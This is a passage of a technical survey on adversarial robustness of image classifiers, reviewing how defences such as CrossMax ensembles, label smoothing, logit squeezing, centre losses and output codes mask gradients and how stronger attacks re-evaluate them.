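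The BIM results imply that DeepFool's CIFAR-100 average of 24.7% is far above the true minimum, unless the pictures that withstood BIM were extraordinarily robust. In standardised units, a change of 0.1 to every pixel value has an L2 norm of about 10% of a typical picture's. BIM with this budget lowered softRmax's accuracy from 56.7% to 9.0%, so a change of roughly 10% or less was enough for about 84% of the correctly classified pictures. DeepFool's average also comes from only 300 pictures. If DeepFool can be this inaccurate on raw logits, the layers of a softRmax network may themselves be hard to approximate linearly. That would also make the magnitude-margin ratio unreliable, since it uses the same approximation.

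### The missing attack on the logits

Neither Wang and Loog nor Ingendaa ran AutoAttack or PGD on the logit margin, and no AutoAttack result for softRmax seems to have been published. SoftRmax preserves the order of the logits, so an attacker can discard it and use existing methods to attack the trained network's logit margin directly. The conservative tail has no effect on that loss.

Putting ordinary softmax back during the attack would be even simpler. Gradients are unlikely to vanish, because training with softRmax keeps the logits small. With ten classes and logits equal to a one-hot vector, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 0.23.

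A proper comparison would apply the protocol from the previous section to a softRmax network and a softmax control, with a budget of 8/255 on the usual pixel scale and steps large enough to cross that budget several times. If accuracy fell to about zero for both, masking would explain all of softRmax's reported gain. If softRmax kept a lead, that part of the gain would come from wider margins.

For now, masking is the better explanation for most of the gain. It explains why the average-sample attack and the borrowed gradients succeed, and it follows directly from the shape of the loss. SoftRmax may also widen the margin somewhat on CIFAR-10, because no white-box attack in either study has brought it down to softmax's level there. On MNIST, the reproduction gives no reason to expect any gain.

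### How CrossMax combines logits

CrossMax changes how an ensemble combines its members' logits before the final softmax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) used it in a three-part defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The network receives each image at four resolutions, from 32×32 pixels down to 4×4, with random noise, shifts and changes in contrast and colour. Small linear classifiers then make predictions from many of the network's intermediate layers, and CrossMax combines these predictions.

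The design rests on the observation that when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a network's final prediction, most earlier layers still favoured the original class. Attacks on early, middle and late layers likewise fooled mainly nearby layers. This is a reason to combine layers in an ensemble, but it doesn't show that they would resist an attack on all of them together.

Averaging the logits would let an attacker win by driving one layer's logit for a wrong class very high. Fort and Lakshminarayanan borrowed their remedy from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. CrossMax works as follows:

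1. For each layer, subtract its largest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the resulting scores across layers, or the $k$-th highest. The released code takes the third highest.

Suppose that two layers see a cat but an attack has fooled the third into seeing a dog:

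| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of layers 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After step 1 | 0, 0, −12 | −3, −1, 0 | −4, −3, −12 |
| After step 2 | 0, 0, −12 | −3, −1, 0 | −1, 0, −9 |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average logits are 2.3 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck, so averaging would predict a dog, while CrossMax still predicts a cat.

In this example, cat's final score is exactly 0 as long as two layers rank it first, and no small change to the logits can lower it. The dog score responds to layer 2 but not to layers 1 or 3. Raising the truck logit in layer 2, where truck does best, lowers the truck score, because step 2 subtracts that layer's value from the others. Which layers affect a score changes whenever the ranking does, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the scores a little further away.

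### The claimed robustness of the ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was close to that of the best published defences, and the CIFAR-100 accuracy was higher than any of theirs. Light adversarial training raised the accuracies to 78% and 51%. All four results come from ensembles of three complete defences, tested on 128 to 512 images.

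They offered an ablation as evidence against gradient masking. On an adversarially trained version for CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 57.8% with the full CrossMax procedure and 39.1% when a plain average replaced the final ranking step. They argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But both versions kept the two subtractions and the random input changes, either of which could mask gradients. Adversarial training would also leave some real robustness however the layers were combined.

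The ablation figures were also noisy. With a plain average, step 1 alone subtracts the same number from every class, which doesn't change the prediction or the softmax output. Accuracy under attack should therefore have been the same with and without step 1, but the reported figures are 48.4% and 40.6%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also considered what the attacks look like. They started from a plain grey picture, followed the gradient towards a class such as apple, and obtained pictures that people could recognise, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. Robust networks often have such interpretable gradients, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network with human-interpretable attacks will also be robust.

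### Attacking the version without CrossMax

Zhang and colleagues tested this defence with the publicly released code, which produces a somewhat weaker network than the largest ones in the original study. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Two standard checks already suggested that these figures were too high. The loss surface was full of spikes, most of which vanished when Zhang and colleagues held the random input changes fixed. In the binarisation test, the original attack found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples, whereas a sound attack should find nearly all.

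Their own attack went around the part that blocked the gradient:

1. Replace CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' logits and run PGD on this version.
2. Average the gradient over several random draws of the input changes.
3. Feed the resulting pictures to the real defence, with CrossMax in place.
4. Where a picture fails to fool it, continue with a few steps of PGD on the real defence, and restart this stage several times.

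Replacing CrossMax changes some predictions, so an attack that succeeds against the averaged version may fail against the real one. The last stage therefore attacks the real version. CrossMax still masks the gradient at this stage, but the picture is already close to an adversarial example, so a few steps are often enough. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 test pictures, except for the last row, which comes from the corrected version of the study.

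| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD on the real defence, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the averaged version, transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Full attack, corrected | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The third row shows that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that plain PGD could find with enough steps. Switching to the averaged version removed another 21 points on CIFAR-10. If CrossMax had really made the network robust, images optimised against a network without it should have transferred poorly to the network with it.

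The interpretable gradients also turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues agree that the defence has them, and they consider the multi-resolution input useful for generating and explaining images. But small, noise-like perturbations can evidently still fool a network even when the larger perturbations that change its output look meaningful to people.

### The error in the first attack and Fort's reply

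The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported much lower final figures, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake to the restarts. Each round began from the image that the previous round had changed and measured the 8/255 budget from there, so the total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could have reached 160/255 after all twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error in December 2024. Their corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives the 10.9% and 13.6% in the table.

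Checking the largest change in the final images would have revealed the error immediately. An attack can be too strong as well as too weak, so a very low robust accuracy needs checking as much as a very high one.

Fort also objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked only a demonstration version. Fort's own attack, which stayed within the budget, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. This figure is preliminary and, like any result from an attack, an upper bound on robust accuracy. It is already less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

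A second objection is that it is unfair to count the network's answer as an error if the attack also changes what people see. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled the defence within the 8/255 budget, a house classified as a road and a sea classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience mostly agreed with the network.

The objection is sound in principle, since the definition of an adversarial example assumes that the true class stays the same. But two selected pictures and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often the attack changes the true class. To account for the drop from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100, the attack would have to change the class that people see in about 34 of every 100 test pictures. To test that, researchers would need to show people a random sample of the attacked pictures, mixed with unattacked ones,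 and let them choose from all 100 classes.

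## Smoothed labels, logit penalties and fixed class targets

A designer can also keep softmax and change the training targets. Label smoothing trains the network to be less confident, logit penalties keep the logits small or similar, and fixed class targets tie each class to a preset point or binary code. All three have given high accuracy under PGD without adversarial training. Stronger attacks removed most of the gain, but the obstacles they had to overcome differed between methods.

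### Label smoothing as a penalty on logit gaps

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the usual one-hot label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$q_k = (1 - \alpha)\, y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K} .$$

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the resulting loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the correct class's lead over every other class:

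$$L_{\text{LS}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{j \neq y} (z_y - z_j) .$$

As the lead grows, cross-entropy falls more and more slowly, but the penalty rises at a constant rate. The total is therefore lowest at a finite lead. If all the wrong logits are equal, this lead is

$$m^* = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right) .$$

With ten classes, the smoothed cross-entropy loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 4.5 for an $\alpha$ of 0.1, or by 0.75 for an $\alpha$ of 0.9. The logits that Fu and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 fit these gaps well. They ranged from −0.55 to 4.5 with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and from −0.08 to 0.7 with an $\alpha$ of 0.9, compared with about −5 to 15 without smoothing.

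The logit gradient of the smoothed loss is $p - q$. For the cat picture with logits of 40, 10 and 0, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is almost zero. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the gradient of the smoothed loss is (0.067, −0.033, −0.033), so training lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. Label smoothing therefore prevents the saturation that made defensive distillation fail.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, generalise the method by letting the share $\alpha$ go to any distribution $q'$ over the classes. The loss becomes

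$$L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_k (y_k - q'_k)\, z_k .$$

The main variant, adversarial label smoothing, gives all the probability taken from the true class to the class with the smallest logit. Another variant gives it to the wrong class with the largest logit, which makes the penalty exactly $\alpha$ times the logit margin. A third, Boltzmann smoothing, uses a temperature to move between adversarial smoothing and an even spread over the wrong classes.

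### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

Label smoothing constrains only the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to every logit would not change the loss. Logit squeezing penalises the logits themselves:

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \beta \, \|Z\|_F ,$$

where $Z$ holds the logits of all the pictures in a training batch and $\|Z\|_F$ is the square root of their summed squares.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed squeezing together with two methods that pair pictures. Both add a penalty of the form

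$$\lambda \, \| z(x) - z(x') \|^2 ,$$

averaged over pairs of pictures. In clean logit pairing, $x$ and $x'$ are two randomly chosen training pictures, usually from different classes. The penalty therefore pulls the logits of, say, a cat and a truck together, which conflicts with telling them apart. Kannan and colleagues had included it only as a control and were surprised that it seemed to work. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, and this led them to try squeezing.

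In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give both the same label. The pairing penalty also teaches it that $x'$ resembles $x$ more than it resembles other pictures of the same class. Unlike the other methods here, adversarial logit pairing needs an attack during training.

### Why small logits need not help

The first-order boundary distance is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. Label smoothing and logit squeezing shrink the logit gap, so they increase the distance only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor. Neither penalty includes the pixel gradients. A network could largely satisfy the squeezing penalty by scaling down its last layer, which doesn't move the decision boundary.

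Shafahi and colleagues hoped that the gradients would shrink anyway, since adversarial training had reduced both the logit gap and the gradient gap. On MNIST, label smoothing shrank the gradient gap, but the logit gap collapsed too, and the estimated distance fell slightly. The result changed when they also added Gaussian noise to the training images. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

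| Training | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, $\sigma$ = 0.5 | 11.2 | 17.5 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha$ = 0.75, no noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha$ = 0.75, $\sigma$ = 0.5 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Logit squeezing, $\beta$ = 2, no noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing, $\beta$ = 2, $\sigma$ = 0.5 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
| Adversarial training | 93.2 | 93.9 |

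Shafahi and colleagues explain that training without noise enforces small gradients only at the training images. Adding noise also enforces them nearby, where attacked images lie. This could plausibly produce real robustness. However, a short attack would give similar results on a network that is flat around each image but steep a little further out.

### The claims for smoothing and squeezing

Goibert and Dohmatob report that label smoothing generally improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN against the FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Label smoothing took no extra training time, and they report that it also raised clean accuracy.

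They also studied a linear classifier, for which they could calculate accuracy under attack exactly. Each of its features had a mean of $\mu_j$ for one class and $-\mu_j$ for the other, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$. The most robust linear classifier gives feature $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j| - \epsilon,\, 0)}{\sigma_j^2} ,$$

so it ignores any feature whose mean an attacker can cancel within the budget. The classifier with the best clean accuracy weighted all the features equally in their example. Adversarial label smoothing gave more weight to the features with large means and did better under attack. Gradient masking can't explain this gain, because the calculation involves no search. But a linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so the example doesn't show what happens between a picture and the boundary in a deep network.

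Shafahi and colleagues claimed that squeezing with noise could outperform adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With an attack budget of 8/255, a network trained with $\beta = 10$ and a noise level of 20 on the 0–255 scale kept 52.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and 48.8% when PGD used the logit margin. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% and 46.9%, respectively.

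Several of their other results suggest that the attacks were too weak. One label-smoothed network kept 46.8% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy but only 19.3% under PGD on the margin. For another, FGSM left 2.0% and 20 steps of PGD left 33.9%, although PGD should be the stronger attack. (Transferred examples also left that network at about 10%, the level of random guessing, so a faulty test run is possible.)

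For one squeezed network, they ran the margin-based attack for more steps. Accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. They describe the network as robust to longer attacks, but concede that under these it was less robust than the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network's accuracy fell from 37.1% at seven steps to 26.0% at 200. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network in that comparison fell only from 20.1% to 16.5%, but it was a weak baseline because its training attack had two steps.

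Shafahi and colleagues checked for masking by plotting the loss along random directions, adding up to nine restarts, and raising the budget until accuracy reached zero. None of these checks is enough to rule out masking. The best remaining figure for squeezing with noise on CIFAR-10 is 40.9%, which is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Better starting points against label smoothing

Fu and colleagues tested plain label smoothing against a wider range of attacks. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 and no added noise, and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The table gives accuracy in percent with an attack budget of 8/255.

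| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| FGSM | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| PGD on the logit margin, 20 steps | 74.1 | 50.7 |
| Margin attack with 18 restarts and changing targets | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| Margin attack with 20 diversified starts | 0.15 | 49.1 |

An undefended network had 0% accuracy under PGD, so smoothing appeared to add about 75 points. The strongest attack removed almost all of that gain. It first moves the image to points where the network's logits differ widely, then runs PGD from each, instead of starting from random noise.

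The PGD results suggest that small steps can make a model look more robust than it is. When Fu and colleagues doubled the number of steps, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.8% because they also halved the step size, and smaller steps were worse at escaping the misleading region around the picture. APGD, which starts with very large steps, was a far stronger attack than PGD with the same loss.

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin in the attack barely helped, unlike in the case of defensive distillation. When the correct logit leads the others by the amount that smoothing aims for, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 0.19 and each wrong class 0.09. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is then large, with an entry of −0.81 for the correct class. Following the gradient from the original picture still leads the attack to a local maximum, so the problem must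 lie in how the logits vary with the pixels.

Label smoothing had already performed poorly at a larger scale. Kannan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and found 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

### Mask-AT

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, used label smoothing to produce gradient masking deliberately. Their training procedure, Mask-AT, works as follows:

1. Add uniform noise to each training picture, with a range of $\eta$ times the perturbation budget.
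2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy picture.
3. Clip the result so that it lies within the budget around the original.
4. Update the weights using cross-entropy with smoothed labels.

A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, a single-step attack, at a budget of 8/255 and tested with 20 steps of PGD. With $\eta$ at 6 and no smoothing, accuracy under attack was 0%. Increasing the smoothing to 0.75 raised it to about 75%, and clean accuracy stayed high. The effect largely disappeared when a ten-step attack replaced FGSM in training.

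Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothed labels weaken the gradients used in training, which leaves the loss smooth near the training pictures but not further away. Smoothing doesn't always weaken these gradients, though. It makes them larger when the network is very confident, as the cat picture with logits of 40, 10 and 0 shows. Their results and those of Fu and colleagues would still fit a loss that is smooth close to the data and rougher further away.

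They warn that this kind of masking can pass the checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed, and they suspect it occurs in two published defences that combine smoothing with single-step attacks. To counter it, they guide PGD with a second network that doesn't mask its gradients. Smoothing doesn't reliably improve adversarial training either. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), smoothing the labels of extra, automatically labelled images reduced robust accuracy.

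### Re-tests of squeezing and pairing

Kannan and colleagues made their largest claim for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet, where they reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks of up to ten steps with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. They also reported 86.4% accuracy for logit squeezing on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, with a fraction of the computation.

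Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered its accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

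Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures were therefore measured on different networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They added Gaussian noise when training with squeezing and clean pairing, as Kannan and colleagues had. On each dataset, they ran PGD first with common settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with many random restarts. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. The attacks in the last two columns use 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the other datasets, and the attack with restarts uses 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the others. Adversarial training here uses attacked images for half of each batch. All figures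 are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Common settings | More, larger steps | Many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial pairing | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 99.1 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
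| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial pairing | 71.5 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 73.8 | 18.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial pairing network | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 46.3 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |

Networks trained with logit squeezing or clean logit pairing kept almost no robust accuracy. Their loss surfaces contained many local maxima, and on some MNIST images only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a loss above log 10, the level that guarantees an error with ten classes. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, well below the 70.6% under PGD with common settings. Comparing the two attacks would therefore have revealed the gradient masking, but SPSA alone would have overstated robust accuracy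 by about 49 points.

These results show that noise doesn't reliably make squeezing an effective defence. Shafahi and colleagues used a much larger squeezing coefficient for their CIFAR-10 networks and tested them with half the budget, so the results don't establish whether those networks are robust. An attack that combined large steps with many restarts might well lower the 40.9% further.

Adversarial pairing is the exception. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as robust as adversarial training or slightly more so, probably mostly because it also trains on attacked pictures. Adding it to full adversarial training, in which every training picture is an attacked one, raised accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4.2 points. On MNIST, the same addition lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach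 and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains elsewhere were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, dropped softmax from training altogether. Their network maps a picture to a feature vector $f(x)$, and every class has a fixed centre $\mu_k$ in the same space. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is half the squared distance to the correct centre:

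$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \| f(x) - \mu_y \|^2 .$$

The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. All the centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and point in directions as far apart as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is about 222.

The argument for robustness starts from earlier theoretical work which found that robust classifiers can need far more training data than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues reason that packing each class's features closely together would give the network enough examples in each region of feature space. Softmax cross-entropy doesn't do this, because it depends only on differences between logits and keeps falling as features move outwards. For the centre loss, they derive a density of training examples at loss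 value $C$ proportional to

$$\frac{N_k \, p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}} ,$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training pictures in class $k$, $p_k(C)$ is the share of them near that loss value, and $d$ is the number of features. As the loss approaches zero, the examples occupy an ever smaller volume, so their density rises steeply.

This argument has a weakness because the density is in feature space, while the attacker changes pixels. A network can map all the training images of cats to nearly the same point in feature space and still map a slightly altered cat image most of the way to the dog centre.

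On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a network trained with the centre loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for softmax cross-entropy. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.9%. Randomly placed centres gave 18.4% under the same PGD attack, so most of the gain didn't depend on the even spacing. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed an average L2 change of 0.17 with the centre loss and 0.07 with cross-entropy.

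Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA with increasing numbers of samples. Accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, approaching the white-box result without falling below it. They took this as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence in three steps:

1. **Inspect the logits.** When they treated the negative distances as logits, the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A lead of 200 is about twice the level at which the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.
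2. **Divide the logits by a large constant.** This had defeated defensive distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Saturation was therefore only part of the problem.
3. **Aim at the centres directly.** They minimised $\| f(x) - \mu_t \|^2$ for each wrong class $t$ in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031, or 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues state that the original study contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues do describe one. Its targeted version minimises the same distance, apart from a factor of one half, and reduced accuracy to only 26.6% after 50 steps. The number of targets probably explains the different results. Pang and colleagues appear to have tried one wrong class per picture. If one attempt leaves about a quarter of the pictures correctly classified, nine attempts could leave almost none.

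Their untargeted attack maximised the distance between the image's features and the correct class centre. The gradient of that loss with respect to the features is $f(x) - \mu_y$, so the attack pushes the features further in the direction they already deviate, even if this doesn't lead towards another centre. SoftRmax's loss has the same flaw, so an adaptive attack can use a defence's own loss and still not optimise for misclassification.

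### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami proposed a defence in 2019 that gives each class a string of bits instead of a point. A separate binary classifier predicts each bit, and the defence returns the class whose code is nearest to the combined prediction. For example, three classes could have these codes:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Cat | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Dog | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Truck | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

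Any two codes differ in four places. If one classifier makes a mistake on a cat, the combined output is still one bit from the cat code and at least three from the others, so the prediction doesn't change. An attacker therefore has to fool several classifiers with the same picture. Each classifier learns a different division of the classes, which should make it harder for an adversarial example to transfer from one to another.

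These codes work well in communications when bit errors are rare and largely independent. But a white-box attacker can use the gradients of all the classifiers together to look for one change to the input that flips the right combination of bits.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. They also plotted accuracy against budget and argued that its rapid fall ruled out gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can beat random guessing, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack was failing.

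The adaptive attack described earlier removed the numerically unstable steps after the classifiers and reduced accuracy to below 5%. The classifiers were much easier to fool at the same time than the error-correction argument had implied.

### Different obstacles and a recent test case

None of these training targets controls how far the logits or features move when the pixels change. Smoothing fixes the size of the logit gap, and the centre loss fixes where a training picture's features should lie. But the distance to the decision boundary also depends on how steeply the logits or features change between that picture and the rival classes.

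The attacks failed in different ways, so a change that makes an attack work against one defence may not help against another. With output codes, changing the calculation that follows the classifiers restored much of the signal. With the centre loss, rescaling helped a little, and choosing better targets accounted for the rest of the improvement. With smoothing, squeezing and clean pairing, the attacks needed larger steps or many more starting points, and for smoothing, switching to the logit margin made almost no difference. Adversarial pairing kept some robustness, but it is the only one of these methods that trains on attacked images.

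Later papers on codes have often used results from weak attacks as baselines. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) claims gains of up to 17.4 percentage points over Verma and Swami's method on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Since the attacks on the earlier method were failing, a higher score may only mean that attacks failed more often on the new one.

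Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, let the network learn its codes from data instead of fixing them by hand. They add penalties that keep the codes of different classes apart and make the bits less correlated, so that several bits are less likely to be wrong at once. They tested three versions with FGSM and PGD but do not state the perturbation budget, and they ran no adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, their most accurate version kept 40.8% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.2% under PGD. Another version, which retrains the network on a finished set of codes, kept 14.5% under PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. On traffic signs, the same version raised accuracy under PGD from 1.8% to 13.0%, but clean accuracy dropped from 92% to 57.9%.

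Even these modest gains may be overstated. The method applies softmax to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes no class can receive a probability above about 0.45. As with heavy label smoothing, the output is flat by design, and ordinary PGD may stop at a local maximum. An attack that maximises the similarity to each wrong class's code in turn, with large steps and many starting points, would test whether any of the gain is real.

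## Whether the training loss enlarges the margin

Ordinary training might also move the decision boundary away from the pictures, without special targets or penalties. Many settings of a network's weights classify every training picture correctly, and the loss and optimiser determine which of them training reaches. Researchers call this implicit regularisation. It helps against an attacker only if it increases the distance from the pictures to the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm, and not if it merely shrinks the loss gradient.

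### Gradient descent on cross-entropy

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, computes a score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the class from its sign. The L2 boundary distance of a correctly classified example is $y\,(w \cdot x) / \|w\|_2$. The classifier's L2 margin is the smallest of these distances over the training set. Unlike the logit margin, the L2 margin stays the same when the weights grow tenfold.

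Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied training data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, turns $w$ towards the direction with the largest L2 margin. This happens from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size, although the loss contains no term for the margin.

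Because the loss has an exponential tail, a well-classified example with logit margin $m$ contributes about $e^{-m}\,y\,x$ to each update. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore outweigh all the others.

In one of their examples, the positive class includes the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative class includes their mirror images through the origin. Suppose $w$ is currently (10, 0), so the boundary is the vertical axis and the two positive points are 0.5 and 1.5 away from it. Their logit margins are 5 and 15, which gives the nearer point about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The next updates therefore add multiples of (0.5, 1.5) to $w$ and tilt the boundary away from that point. In the limit, $w$ points along (1, 1) and both points are 1.41 from the boundary.

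Other losses can have the same effect if their tails are light enough. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for a large family of losses that fall faster than any polynomial, and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails.

The margin approaches its maximum very slowly, however. After $t$ steps, the loss is proportional to $1/t$, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Halving the gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. This fits Wang and Loog's observation that a badly placed softmax boundary hardly moved in later epochs.

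The logit margins of the nearest examples grow like $\log t$ and their logit gradients shrink like $1/t$. Long training therefore widens the L2 margin only a little but saturates the output, so an attack on cross-entropy may greatly overestimate how much robustness the network has gained. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, the norm of its last layer doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error improved from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss more than doubled because the network became more confident about its remaining mistakes.

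### What carries over to deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all weights by a positive $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Dividing the smallest logit margin in the training set by $\|\theta\|_2^L$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights, gives a normalised margin that doesn't change when all weights are scaled up together.

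Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough. The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin but may not reach it.

The normalisation uses the size of the weights, but an attacker changes the pixels. The distance to the decision boundary also depends on how fast the output can change with the pixels, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's lower bound, and the theorem does not guarantee that this rate is small.

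Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a step size that increased as the loss fell. They needed special arithmetic because the final loss was about $10^{-882}$.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

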